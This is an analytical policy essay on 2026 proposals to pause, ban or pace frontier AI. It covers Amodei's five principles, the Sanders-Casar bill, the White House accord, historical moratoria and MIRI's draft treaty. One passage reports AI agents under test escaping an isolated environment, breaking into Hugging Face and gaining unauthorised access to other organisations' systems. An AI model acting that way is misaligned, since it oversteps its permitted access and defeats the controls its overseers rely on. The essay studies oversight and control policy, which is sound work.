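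2. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test the models, and a regulator could block a model that was too dangerous.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with about the same access as employees.
4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help build its successors.
5. Companies could pass certain levels of capability only if their safeguards had improved to match.

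Amodei proposes the waiting period as a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build the next generation of AI. When the process is fully automated, no human takes part. Amodei thinks today's models cannot do this but may be able to soon, and that no company should try it. He compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

An example with invented numbers shows how the rod would work. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build a model, and each new model halves the time needed for the next. The second model takes six months and the fifth only about 23 days. If each model had to wait 90 days before it could help with the next, the second would take about nine months, half as long again, and the fifth up to 113 days, almost five times as long. The wait therefore causes a proportionally larger delay when progress is faster. The true delay would be shorter, because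 older models could still help in the meantime.

This also explains why some safety researchers think the proposal is too weak. Even with a 90-day wait, a company could go through up to four generations of models a year. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, said that nothing Amodei proposes would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, raised the more basic objection that nobody knows how to reliably measure a model's future dangers, so official approval might only make risky work look safe.

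Anthropic has applied a weaker version to itself. When it has a new frontier model, one that advances the state of the art, it waits 14 days before using it in research on more capable successors. It also postponed pretraining its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and costly first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. The company wanted time to protect the model against theft and to make it behave as intended more reliably.

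A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published a statement. According to *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), they asked for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and said that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each new level of capability. This sounds similar to the Sanders and Casar bill but differs in principle, because the legislators want no system that is smarter than people, while OpenAI's leaders assume there will be one and want to limit how much smarter it gets.

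### What is actually in force?

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar bill | In committee | Yes |
| Amodei's five principles | Outline by a company | Yes, through a regulator |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | No |
| California's 2025 law on frontier AI | In force | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No |

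The two state laws require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Neither requires a company to get permission to train or release a model. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The compromise that became state law is therefore transparency, which is roughly what Amodei was asking for in 2025.

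On 29 September Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that voluntary promises are not enough, since a single company that breaks them can put the public at risk.

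The accord came six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill and a week after Trump told the United Nations that America would "encourage" superintelligence and "not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported. The companies' leaders had already been asking for oversight for weeks, and Trump had spent part of that September discussing AI with China's president, so the accord may not have been a concession to supporters of a ban. Trump also gave up very little, because the accord is not binding. His Executive Order 14409 still rules out mandatory licensing of new models.

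In June 2026 the White House used export controls to take Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 off the market, for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. As the blogger thezvi recounts in *AI #173*, officials had learned that users could get Fable to find security weaknesses by asking it to fix computer code, and they wanted Anthropic to prevent this before the model returned. The halt fits the definition of a moratorium, though a very narrow one, and it was temporary, since by November Anthropic was selling newer versions of both models. The administration refuses to slow AI in general, but it evidently can stop a particular product within hours and is willing to do so.

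### Did the demands come before the shift?

Amodei's public statements make it possible to date one influential executive's change of mind.

| Date | What he wanted from federal law | New since his previous statement |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Companies disclose how they test for risks and reduce them | |
| January 2026 | Start with transparency | The superintelligence statement |
| June 2026 | Mandatory tests and audits, with power to block or reverse a release | The data-centre moratorium bill |
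| 12 September 2026 | A slower pace, so that safety can keep up | The agent incidents, Sanders's letter, the announcement of the ban |
| 30 November 2026 | Five principles, including the waiting period | The ban bill's introduction, the White House accord, the midterm elections |

The first two entries come from CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* and SiliconANGLE (2026). Amodei's position hardly changed between them, although Hinton, Bengio and many others had called for a halt in the meantime. In February 2026 Anthropic even dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and said it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

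The step from transparency to mandatory testing came in June 2026, when Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. A Hacker News reader posted a passage, apparently from the essay, that compares frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they fly. The July incidents and the superintelligence ban came later, so they cannot explain this step. The data-centre bill came earlier, but it dealt with construction, jobs and electricity, and there is no sign that Amodei was responding to it.

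Other people were also drafting stricter rules by then. In October 2025, Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a prominent proposal for a federal law, would have required disclosure while leaving AI development unregulated. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which opens with a title on the governance of frontier AI. Models became much more capable between the two proposals, which may be enough to explain the move towards stricter rules.

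The largest step, from testing to slowing down, is the hardest to interpret. By 12 September Amodei had seen the incidents, received Sanders's letter and watched Sanders announce a ban, so timing alone cannot show how much each contributed.

### Did anyone position themselves against the ban?

Amodei explicitly placed himself between a halt and unrestricted development. In his November essay, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not develop it first, AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. But he said he was still convinced of the need to slow down.

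This is as close as any executive has come to presenting restrictions as the alternative to a pause. It does not show that he would have proposed less if nobody had wanted a pause. He wrote that he "continue[d] to think" a pause was wrong, so he was repeating an old view, and he does not mention the Sanders and Casar bill in the passages quoted in news reports.

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for AI safety, told Roll Call that the legislators behind the bill deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary". A moderate campaigner could use the proposed ban to look reasonable by comparison. But Steinhauser had already called for an enforceable deal between Trump and China's president earlier that month, so the ban did not create his position.

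On the day Sanders announced the ban, a House Democrat and a House Republican introduced a milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal agency would publish voluntary guidelines for deploying AI agents safely, Common Dreams reported. They must have written the bill before they could read Sanders's announcement, so the ban cannot have persuaded them to propose it, though it may have made their bill look modest.

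There is also some evidence that calls for a ban discredit milder proposals by association. Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, a phrase broad enough to cover an inspection treaty as well as a ban. When Amodei proposed his waiting period, a start-up founder called the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He complained that Amodei had thought about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who would hold power over it. Critics like him already see pacing as the extreme position. Some supporters of a halt also fail to distinguish it from a delay. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) described Anthropic's six-week delay as "halting development of its most advanced AI models".

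### Were the incidents enough?

In July OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and Meta acknowledged a similar case. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Sanders's office gave these incidents as the reason for the proposed ban. A bipartisan group of ten House members also cited escaped agents when they asked their leaders to speed up milder oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

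The incidents may therefore have caused both the ban demand and the executives' new caution, even if neither influenced the other. The companies probably also partly influenced the campaigners, since Sanders built his case largely from what the executives had said. In August he told them to "stand by your words", and his office listed companies' own promises to pause if their technology became hard to control.

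Google offers a rough comparison. Its leaders heard the same demand for a ban, and one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. But Google was not among the companies whose incidents Sanders's office listed, and it does not seem to have slowed down, releasing four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. If the demand for a ban or the speed of AI research were enough to make a company more cautious, Google should have become more cautious too. Incidents therefore seem to explain caution better, though a handful of companies is a very small sample and Google may have seen a chance to catch up.

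Amodei said that no security incident had caused the six-week delay, which counts against a simple version of this explanation, in which each accident produces a pause. The summer's events may still have raised the standard of security that Anthropic thought it needed.

The best evidence that the threat of legislation mattered is the change in Anthropic's position between October and the end of November. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, points out that Anthropic has backed only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. About six weeks later, Amodei wanted a regulator with much wider power to block models, and wanted states to be free to go further.

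In between, the Democrats had won control of Congress from January 2027. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* links the essay to that change. A company that expects Congress to legislate has good reason to propose rules it can accept, especially when some legislators want to criminalise its main business. This would be the bargaining mechanism, and it fits the timing better than the July incidents do, because the company already knew about those when it backed the October draft.

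However, no memo or statement shows that Anthropic reasoned this way. Bullock himself doubts that Anthropic's position has changed at all, and predicts that it will keep opposing strong laws whatever Amodei writes. He suggested testing this by having somebody draft the bill that the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.

### Has anyone slowed down?

Anthropic's longest delay of 2026 began before the agent incidents and the ban bill, so neither could have prompted it. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the software blog Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of its lead.

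Outsiders cannot easily check the later delay, to pretraining. The blog Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day pretraining begins. It also found that Anthropic had listed the delay as a risk to investors in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. Five weeks later, Amodei presented the delay as an example to the industry. The blogger still believes that something was postponed, because lying in a prospectus is dangerous.

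Companies kept releasing new models in the meantime. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the first pacing essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. By the end of the month it had paused the general release of further frontier models until it could better detect misuse. On 1 December, the day after the second essay, Amazon introduced a large new model that anyone can download and modify. Regulators would struggle to recall such a model, so a rule covering only a few leading laboratories would miss part of the problem.

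Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. By that measure the delay was a real sacrifice, but it is much shorter than the six months proposed in the 2023 letter, and it applies to one company's next model rather than the whole industry.

### Voters and the midterm elections

In his 2 December speech, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and said that 70 percent of Americans oppose AI data centres in their communities and that 81 percent think Congress is doing too little to regulate AI. He added that 46 of 47 communities had voted to halt or limit data centre construction, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence ‘a national emergency’ in Senate speech*.

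He selected these figures himself, and none of them measures support for a ban on superintelligence. A voter who wants Congress to do more might be content with safety tests, and someone who opposes a local data centre may be thinking about noise or electricity bills. The local votes include milder limits as well as moratoria, so they don't show how many places wanted a complete stop.

Local halts on data centre construction suggest that a moratorium is easiest to get where a project already needs approval. A town can often refuse a building permit, but nobody in the United States has a general power to refuse a training run. Similarly, GM crops needed approval in Europe, while companies could often sell nanomaterials without it. If the local halts spread, they could slow AI indirectly by limiting the computing power available for it, although companies could build elsewhere.

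AI also became a subject for national politicians in the autumn of 2026. Several possible candidates for the 2028 presidential election published AI plans in September, including Wes Moore, the Democratic governor of Maryland, who proposed regulation the day before Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. Casar wanted the ban to be a priority if Democrats won the midterms. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, has since asked her party to put a pause and a ban at the top of its agenda from the first day. No prominent American politician had asked for such a ban before September, so these calls are good evidence that the Overton window has widened.

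The Democrats' victory is weak evidence that the policy centre has moved. Sanders told the Senate that voters "in every part of this country" had responded well to candidates who opposed the advance of AI, but the victory had many possible causes, and the party's leaders have not adopted the ban. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January. If both houses passed it, Trump could veto it, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in each. Any law based on Amodei's outline would face the same obstacle.

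## What can AI advocates learn from the precedents, and where do the comparisons fail?

Supporters of the Sanders and Casar bill can want different things from it. Reformers may think that licences and outside tests would make AI safe enough, and hope that the threat of a ban will push companies to accept them. Others may think that only a halt will do, because nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely. If Congress drops the ban and passes a licensing law, the reformers will have succeeded, but those who wanted a halt will have failed unless the law reduces the danger or makes a halt easier to get later.

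Advocates who disagree about whether to demand a pause often have different aims. The precedents are more encouraging for those who want reform than for those who want a lasting stop, because most of the calls that changed policy led to rules for continuing the work.

### Asking for more than you want

A reformer who demands a ban only as leverage might get the ban, which she doesn't want, or companies might refuse to concede because they doubt that she could win it. If she admits that licensing is her real aim, the threat loses its force, but if she hides it, companies have no reason to think that a concession will end the campaign.

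An advocate who calls for a ban she doesn't want misleads people who give money or march because they do want one. The problem is worse for scientists, because a scientist who calls for a halt is also telling the public how dangerous she thinks the work is. If she exaggerates for effect, people have less reason to believe her next warning.

Advocates don't have to bluff, though. English Nature and the Five Year Freeze made very different demands about GM crops in Britain, and the contrast may have helped English Nature, but each group asked for what it wanted.

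Supporters of a halt face the opposite temptation of asking only for transparency because it sounds reasonable. They can back a transparency law as an improvement without misleading anyone if they also say they don't think it is enough.

### Does a pause campaign give moderates room?

Holly Elmore recalls in *Overton window shift amnesia* that when she began organising the campaign group PauseAI US in 2023, AI safety experts in Berkeley told her a pause was all but impossible and human extinction was too weird a subject for a mass movement. By June 2026, she writes, Americans ranked the dangers of AI above abortion and guns as an issue, and the former presidential candidate Mitt Romney had called extinction risk "our highest and most urgent national priority".

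Elmore sincerely wants an indefinite global pause, but she has argued since 2023 that demanding one also helps moderates. She draws on the animal welfare movement, where companies are more willing to negotiate with reformers when more radical groups might otherwise break into their farms and film the animals. At the time, most people in AI safety were doing technical research or quietly seeking influence in government, and hardly anyone was pressuring companies from outside. She expected talk of a pause to make licensing seem less drastic and to make companies justify building such systems at all. She also thought "pause" was hard to misinterpret in a harmful way, whereas "regulate AI" could mean almost anything.

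Her examples are good evidence that the Overton window has moved, but they don't show that pause campaigners moved it, since AI systems also became far more capable in those three years. She also counts the export controls on Claude Fable as a partial pause, but officials imposed them because of a security weakness.

Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, argues in *Press Play To Continue* that a pause is "bad policy and worse politics", even for someone mainly worried about catastrophe. He was writing in the spring of 2026, just after Sanders introduced his data-centre moratorium. Leicht thinks the present situation is unusually lucky because progress depends on huge data centres that governments can see, several private companies compete for the lead, and democracies control most of the supply chain. If a pause disrupted these conditions, whoever restarted the work might be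 harder to influence.

Leicht also thinks the radical flank effect will not work here, because it requires moderates who share the radicals' goal but want gentler means. The Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman instead attacked the whole premise of the data-centre bill within hours. Leicht expects other moderates to condemn the moratorium too, as an easy way to show that they are not against technology. He predicts that if they borrow anything from it, they will borrow its concern about jobs, not extinction.

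Leicht's most serious objection is that a pause in the United States alone would be worse than no pause, even though a partial victory is better than none in most policy areas. The coalition against AI includes people worried about work, electricity bills and the power of technology companies, and each of these groups has more supporters than the safety campaigners do. If the campaign succeeded, politicians facing an election would probably pass a domestic moratorium and leave the difficult treaty for later. Money, chips and researchers would then move abroad, where American voters have no say.

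Events since the spring have weakened Leicht's argument about moderates. In November Amodei rejected a pause outright, much as Leicht had predicted, but in the same essay he asked for a regulator that could block dangerous models. Someone can evidently condemn a halt and still propose stricter rules, even if the demand for a halt was not Amodei's reason for proposing them.

His objection to a domestic pause is much harder to answer. Elmore and most other pause advocates agree that a pause has to be global, but they can't stop legislators from passing a national one. The data-centre bill also undermines Elmore's claim that "pause" is hard to misinterpret, because the bill's conditions cover jobs, wealth and electricity as well as safety.

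Leicht would start with transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, then build a market for independent audits, and then use what the auditors learn to design narrow rules. This plan takes time, so anyone who expects superintelligence within a few years will worry that the rules would come too late.

### Can a compromise get in the way?

Simon Lermen thinks that moderates can do harm by making inadequate measures look sufficient. In *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, he points out that people who want to discredit a position can invent a milder one to make the original look extreme. He imagines three people exploring a cave as stones begin to fall. One wants to go deeper, one wants to leave, and the moderate suggests wearing helmets. Then a large rock falls, which might have persuaded everyone to leave. Instead, the moderate finally persuades the reckless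 explorer to wear a helmet, and they carry on.

The story assumes what is in dispute, that the cave will collapse and helmets won't help. Lermen offers no data, but the "build-down" is close to what he describes. It drew senators away from the nuclear freeze and helped the White House get the MX missile.

The 1990 European law on GM crops was a compromise, but it made approval compulsory, which later allowed five governments to bring about a halt. Supporters of an AI halt might therefore judge a compromise by whether it gives somebody the power to refuse approval. By that standard, a licensing law is better than the voluntary White House accord, which gives nobody that power.

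### Whose judgement suffers?

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spends much of his time trying to persuade AI companies to adopt fairly cheap safety measures. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he argues that this keeps him honest, because company staff know the subject and will notice a weak argument. In his view, campaigners can get away with slogans because the voters and politicians whose attention they need know much less. They also find it harder to tell whether a politician who claims to agree with them means it, whereas he can see whether a company does what he asked.

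Shlegeris adds many caveats, including that working inside an AI company carries substantial risks of its own and that none of this proves moderates have the better strategy.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that people who want to be accepted as moderates end up believing whatever sounds moderate. MIRI, a non-profit in Berkeley, expects superintelligence to cause human extinction unless the world stops its development. His example was a forecast associated with the funder Open Philanthropy, which in 2021 put the median date for human-level AI around 2050. Another commenter answered that moderate beliefs differ from moderate strategies. A person can think catastrophe likely and still work full-time on small improvements, just as a voter with unusual opinions may still choose between the main parties.

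In the same comment, Yudkowsky misstated a claim from a report he was criticising. Other readers corrected him, and he accepted the correction. Shlegeris says an informed audience provides this kind of check.

The precedents suggest that insiders and outsiders make different mistakes. The ETC Group, an outsider, was right about the gap in the law but would have benefited from having toxicologists check its claim that nanoparticles are toxic as a class. The biologists at Asilomar, who were insiders, designed serious containment rules but left little time to discuss who should decide.

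### What the GM protests suggest

In his longer study of the European campaign against GM crops, Charlie Harrison asked whether protests could lead the United States to unilaterally pause AI within about five years. He spent 70 to 80 hours on the history and surveyed six expert historians, then spent about ten more hours on what social movement research might mean for AI. His account of the 1990s therefore has a firmer basis than his advice to AI campaigners.

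Harrison counts the cloning of Dolly the sheep, mad cow disease and the arrival of the first GM crops among the triggers of European opposition to GM food. None of these showed that GM food was harmful, so he concludes that a trigger doesn't have to be a disaster. He suggests that a strike by AI safety researchers or mass redundancies might be enough. The escapes of AI agents in July 2026 were a more relevant warning than anything the GM campaigners had, but they did not lead to a general pause.

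Harrison thinks injustice, not probabilities, mobilises people. GM campaigners blamed Monsanto, with slogans like "Monsatan", while AI protesters in 2023 carried signs about a 10 percent chance of extinction. He suggests attacking the idea that a few executives should be allowed to take this risk on everyone's behalf.

He also recommends broad coalitions. Consumer groups, farmers and religious groups opposed GM crops, and he sees artists who are suing AI companies as natural allies. He is more doubtful about groups that fight algorithmic discrimination, because some of them dismiss talk of extinction. This advice conflicts with Leicht's warning, since each new ally will want a say in the terms of a halt. A broad coalition makes a halt more likely, but the terms may not be the ones safety campaigners wanted.

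Harrison concluded that a unilateral American pause was possible but would be difficult to achieve soon, mainly because no party in power supported one. Campaigners have since gained Sanders and Casar as allies. But Europe's Green parties were in several governments whose votes could block an approval, while Sanders is one of a hundred senators and has no approval process to block.

His advice also rests mainly on one campaign, which succeeded.

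### Where AI differs from the earlier cases

| Difference | Effect on a halt | Effect on a compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Few developers, very large revenue | Easier to enforce, harder to adopt | Easier |
| Military rivalry | Much harder for one country alone | Harder if it slows development |
| Speed of change | Harder to maintain | Harder to keep up to date |
| Disputed and partly unseen harms | Harder | Easier to adopt, harder to rely on |
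| Use across the economy | Harder, but less so if current models stay | More allies, harder to write |

**Developers.** Few people can build the most advanced models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the leading companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, and cites the head of an Amazon laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for such a model. Inspectors could keep track of a field this small. But most earlier halts cost industry little, and AI companies have far more to lose than the GM seed business, which had global sales of $2.3 billion in 1999. A compromise is still easier with few companies, because each may accept a limit if its main rivals have to accept it too.

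The biologists who called for a moratorium in 1974 did not have to worry that a pause would help the Soviet Union win a war. Scher and colleagues think that an American pause on AI might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. But rivalry can also give governments a reason to want a mutual limit, as the nuclear freeze movement hoped. Barnett and Scher describe a future in which countries slow each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025). They doubt that this arrangement would be stable, and a government in that position might prefer inspections.

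The number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in two years and 10²² in a little over six. Any fixed threshold, whether for a halt or for licensing, would soon let through models it was meant to catch. Legislation may be too slow to keep up, since the EU took more than four years after its governments' 1999 ultimatum just to finish its laws on GM food.

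One answer is to limit the rate of change directly. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that can learn about a technology's dangers either by scaling it up or by waiting. Scaling up cannot be undone, and waiting delays the benefits. The company also gains more than society if things go well, or bears less of the harm if they go badly. A regulator caps the technology's scale in each period and revises the cap as evidence arrives.

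In one model of technology regulation, capping how fast a company may go provably gives society the best worst-case result, whatever the company privately knows. The company may go slower than the cap because waiting could reveal bad news, and society benefits from that caution too. A moratorium in this model is a cap that stays where it is until the evidence improves. The proof assumes one company and a regulator who can enforce the cap, so it leaves out the rivalry that makes AI difficult to regulate. It also doesn't determine how strict the cap should be, which depends on how dangerous the regulator thinks the technology is.

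**Harms.** In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI comes to outperform people at everything, while most put it lower. The biologists of the 1970s could test whether their weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory, but nobody can confidently predict what a new AI model will be able to do before its developers train it. This uncertainty favours compromises based on testing, since companies can agree to tests without admitting that the danger is real, although tests can miss a dangerous ability.

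European shoppers gave up almost nothing when GM food disappeared, but many people now use AI at work. These people would lose less from a halt to new training than from a ban on use, because they could keep the models they have. Wide use also creates more critics, including artists, office workers and people who live near data centres, and each group has its own idea of an acceptable compromise.

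### Testing a draft treaty against the precedents

Advocates of a halt have to decide what would stop, who could enforce it, what evidence would end it, and which smaller measure they would accept. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, is one of the few proposals detailed enough to test on all four points.

The MIRI draft is much more specific than Bill Joy's call to relinquish whole fields of technology. It mostly limits computing power:

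| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, using approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of existing models, above 10²³ operations | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, and slightly below what DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model in mid-2025, took to train. People could keep using existing models, and there could be exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars.

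The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, because models would otherwise keep improving while staying below the limit. This is the least precise part of the proposal and the closest to what Joy proposed. The draft concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea and tries to keep the restriction narrow.

Nobody has the power to refuse training runs worldwide, so the draft creates a body with that power, under a council whose only members at first would be the United States and China. Countries would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into monitored buildings. Sixteen of these Nvidia AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they carry out about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so a run of 10²² operations would take a week and one of 10²⁴ about two years. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could do the larger run in under three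 hours, so inspectors would start with the biggest data centres.

Enforcement has two serious weaknesses. The council must agree by consensus to inspect a suspected secret site, so China or the United States could veto an inspection of itself, and the other country would have to rely on spies and whistleblowers. Chips are also easy to move, and smugglers have already taken an estimated 100,000 to one million H100s into China.

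The draft allows countries to sabotage or bomb facilities as a last resort if sanctions and diplomacy fail, including the facilities of countries that never joined. Members would promise not to retaliate, but that promise would not bind countries outside the agreement. Under earlier moratoria, most scientists risked nothing worse than losing their funding. Leicht doubts that the United States could persuade or force every country to join, and the industry could move to a single country that refused.

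The draft's conditions for ending a halt would be harder to check than the EU's, which were mainly laws on labelling and tracing GM food. Scher and colleagues suggest that a halt might end after researchers had built a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Ending it would also require a consensus that the methods worked, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious project under global monitoring.

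These are reasonable things to want, but experts could argue about them indefinitely, and the articles on revision and duration don't define a test for them. The agreement would have no end date, and both the United States and China would have to agree to loosen it, so either could keep the halt in place forever. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but only by giving up its large chip clusters. Although the draft is intended as a moratorium, it would therefore be close to a ban in practice.

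The deadlock over cloning shows what can happen when neither side will accept part of what it wants. MIRI's researchers think only a halt is safe, but they have listed smaller steps they would support. The United States and China could set up hotlines, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids and hospitals, and notify each other before large training runs. Barnett and Scher also propose an "off switch", meaning the laws, inspectors and technical controls that would let governments stop AI development if they decided to. Someone who doubts that a halt is needed could still want governments to be able to order one.

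Leicht and MIRI both call for companies to tell governments more about their models, for whistleblowers to be better protected, and for officials to understand what they are told. Leicht would then see whether audits and narrow rules were enough, while MIRI would use the same information to prepare for a halt.
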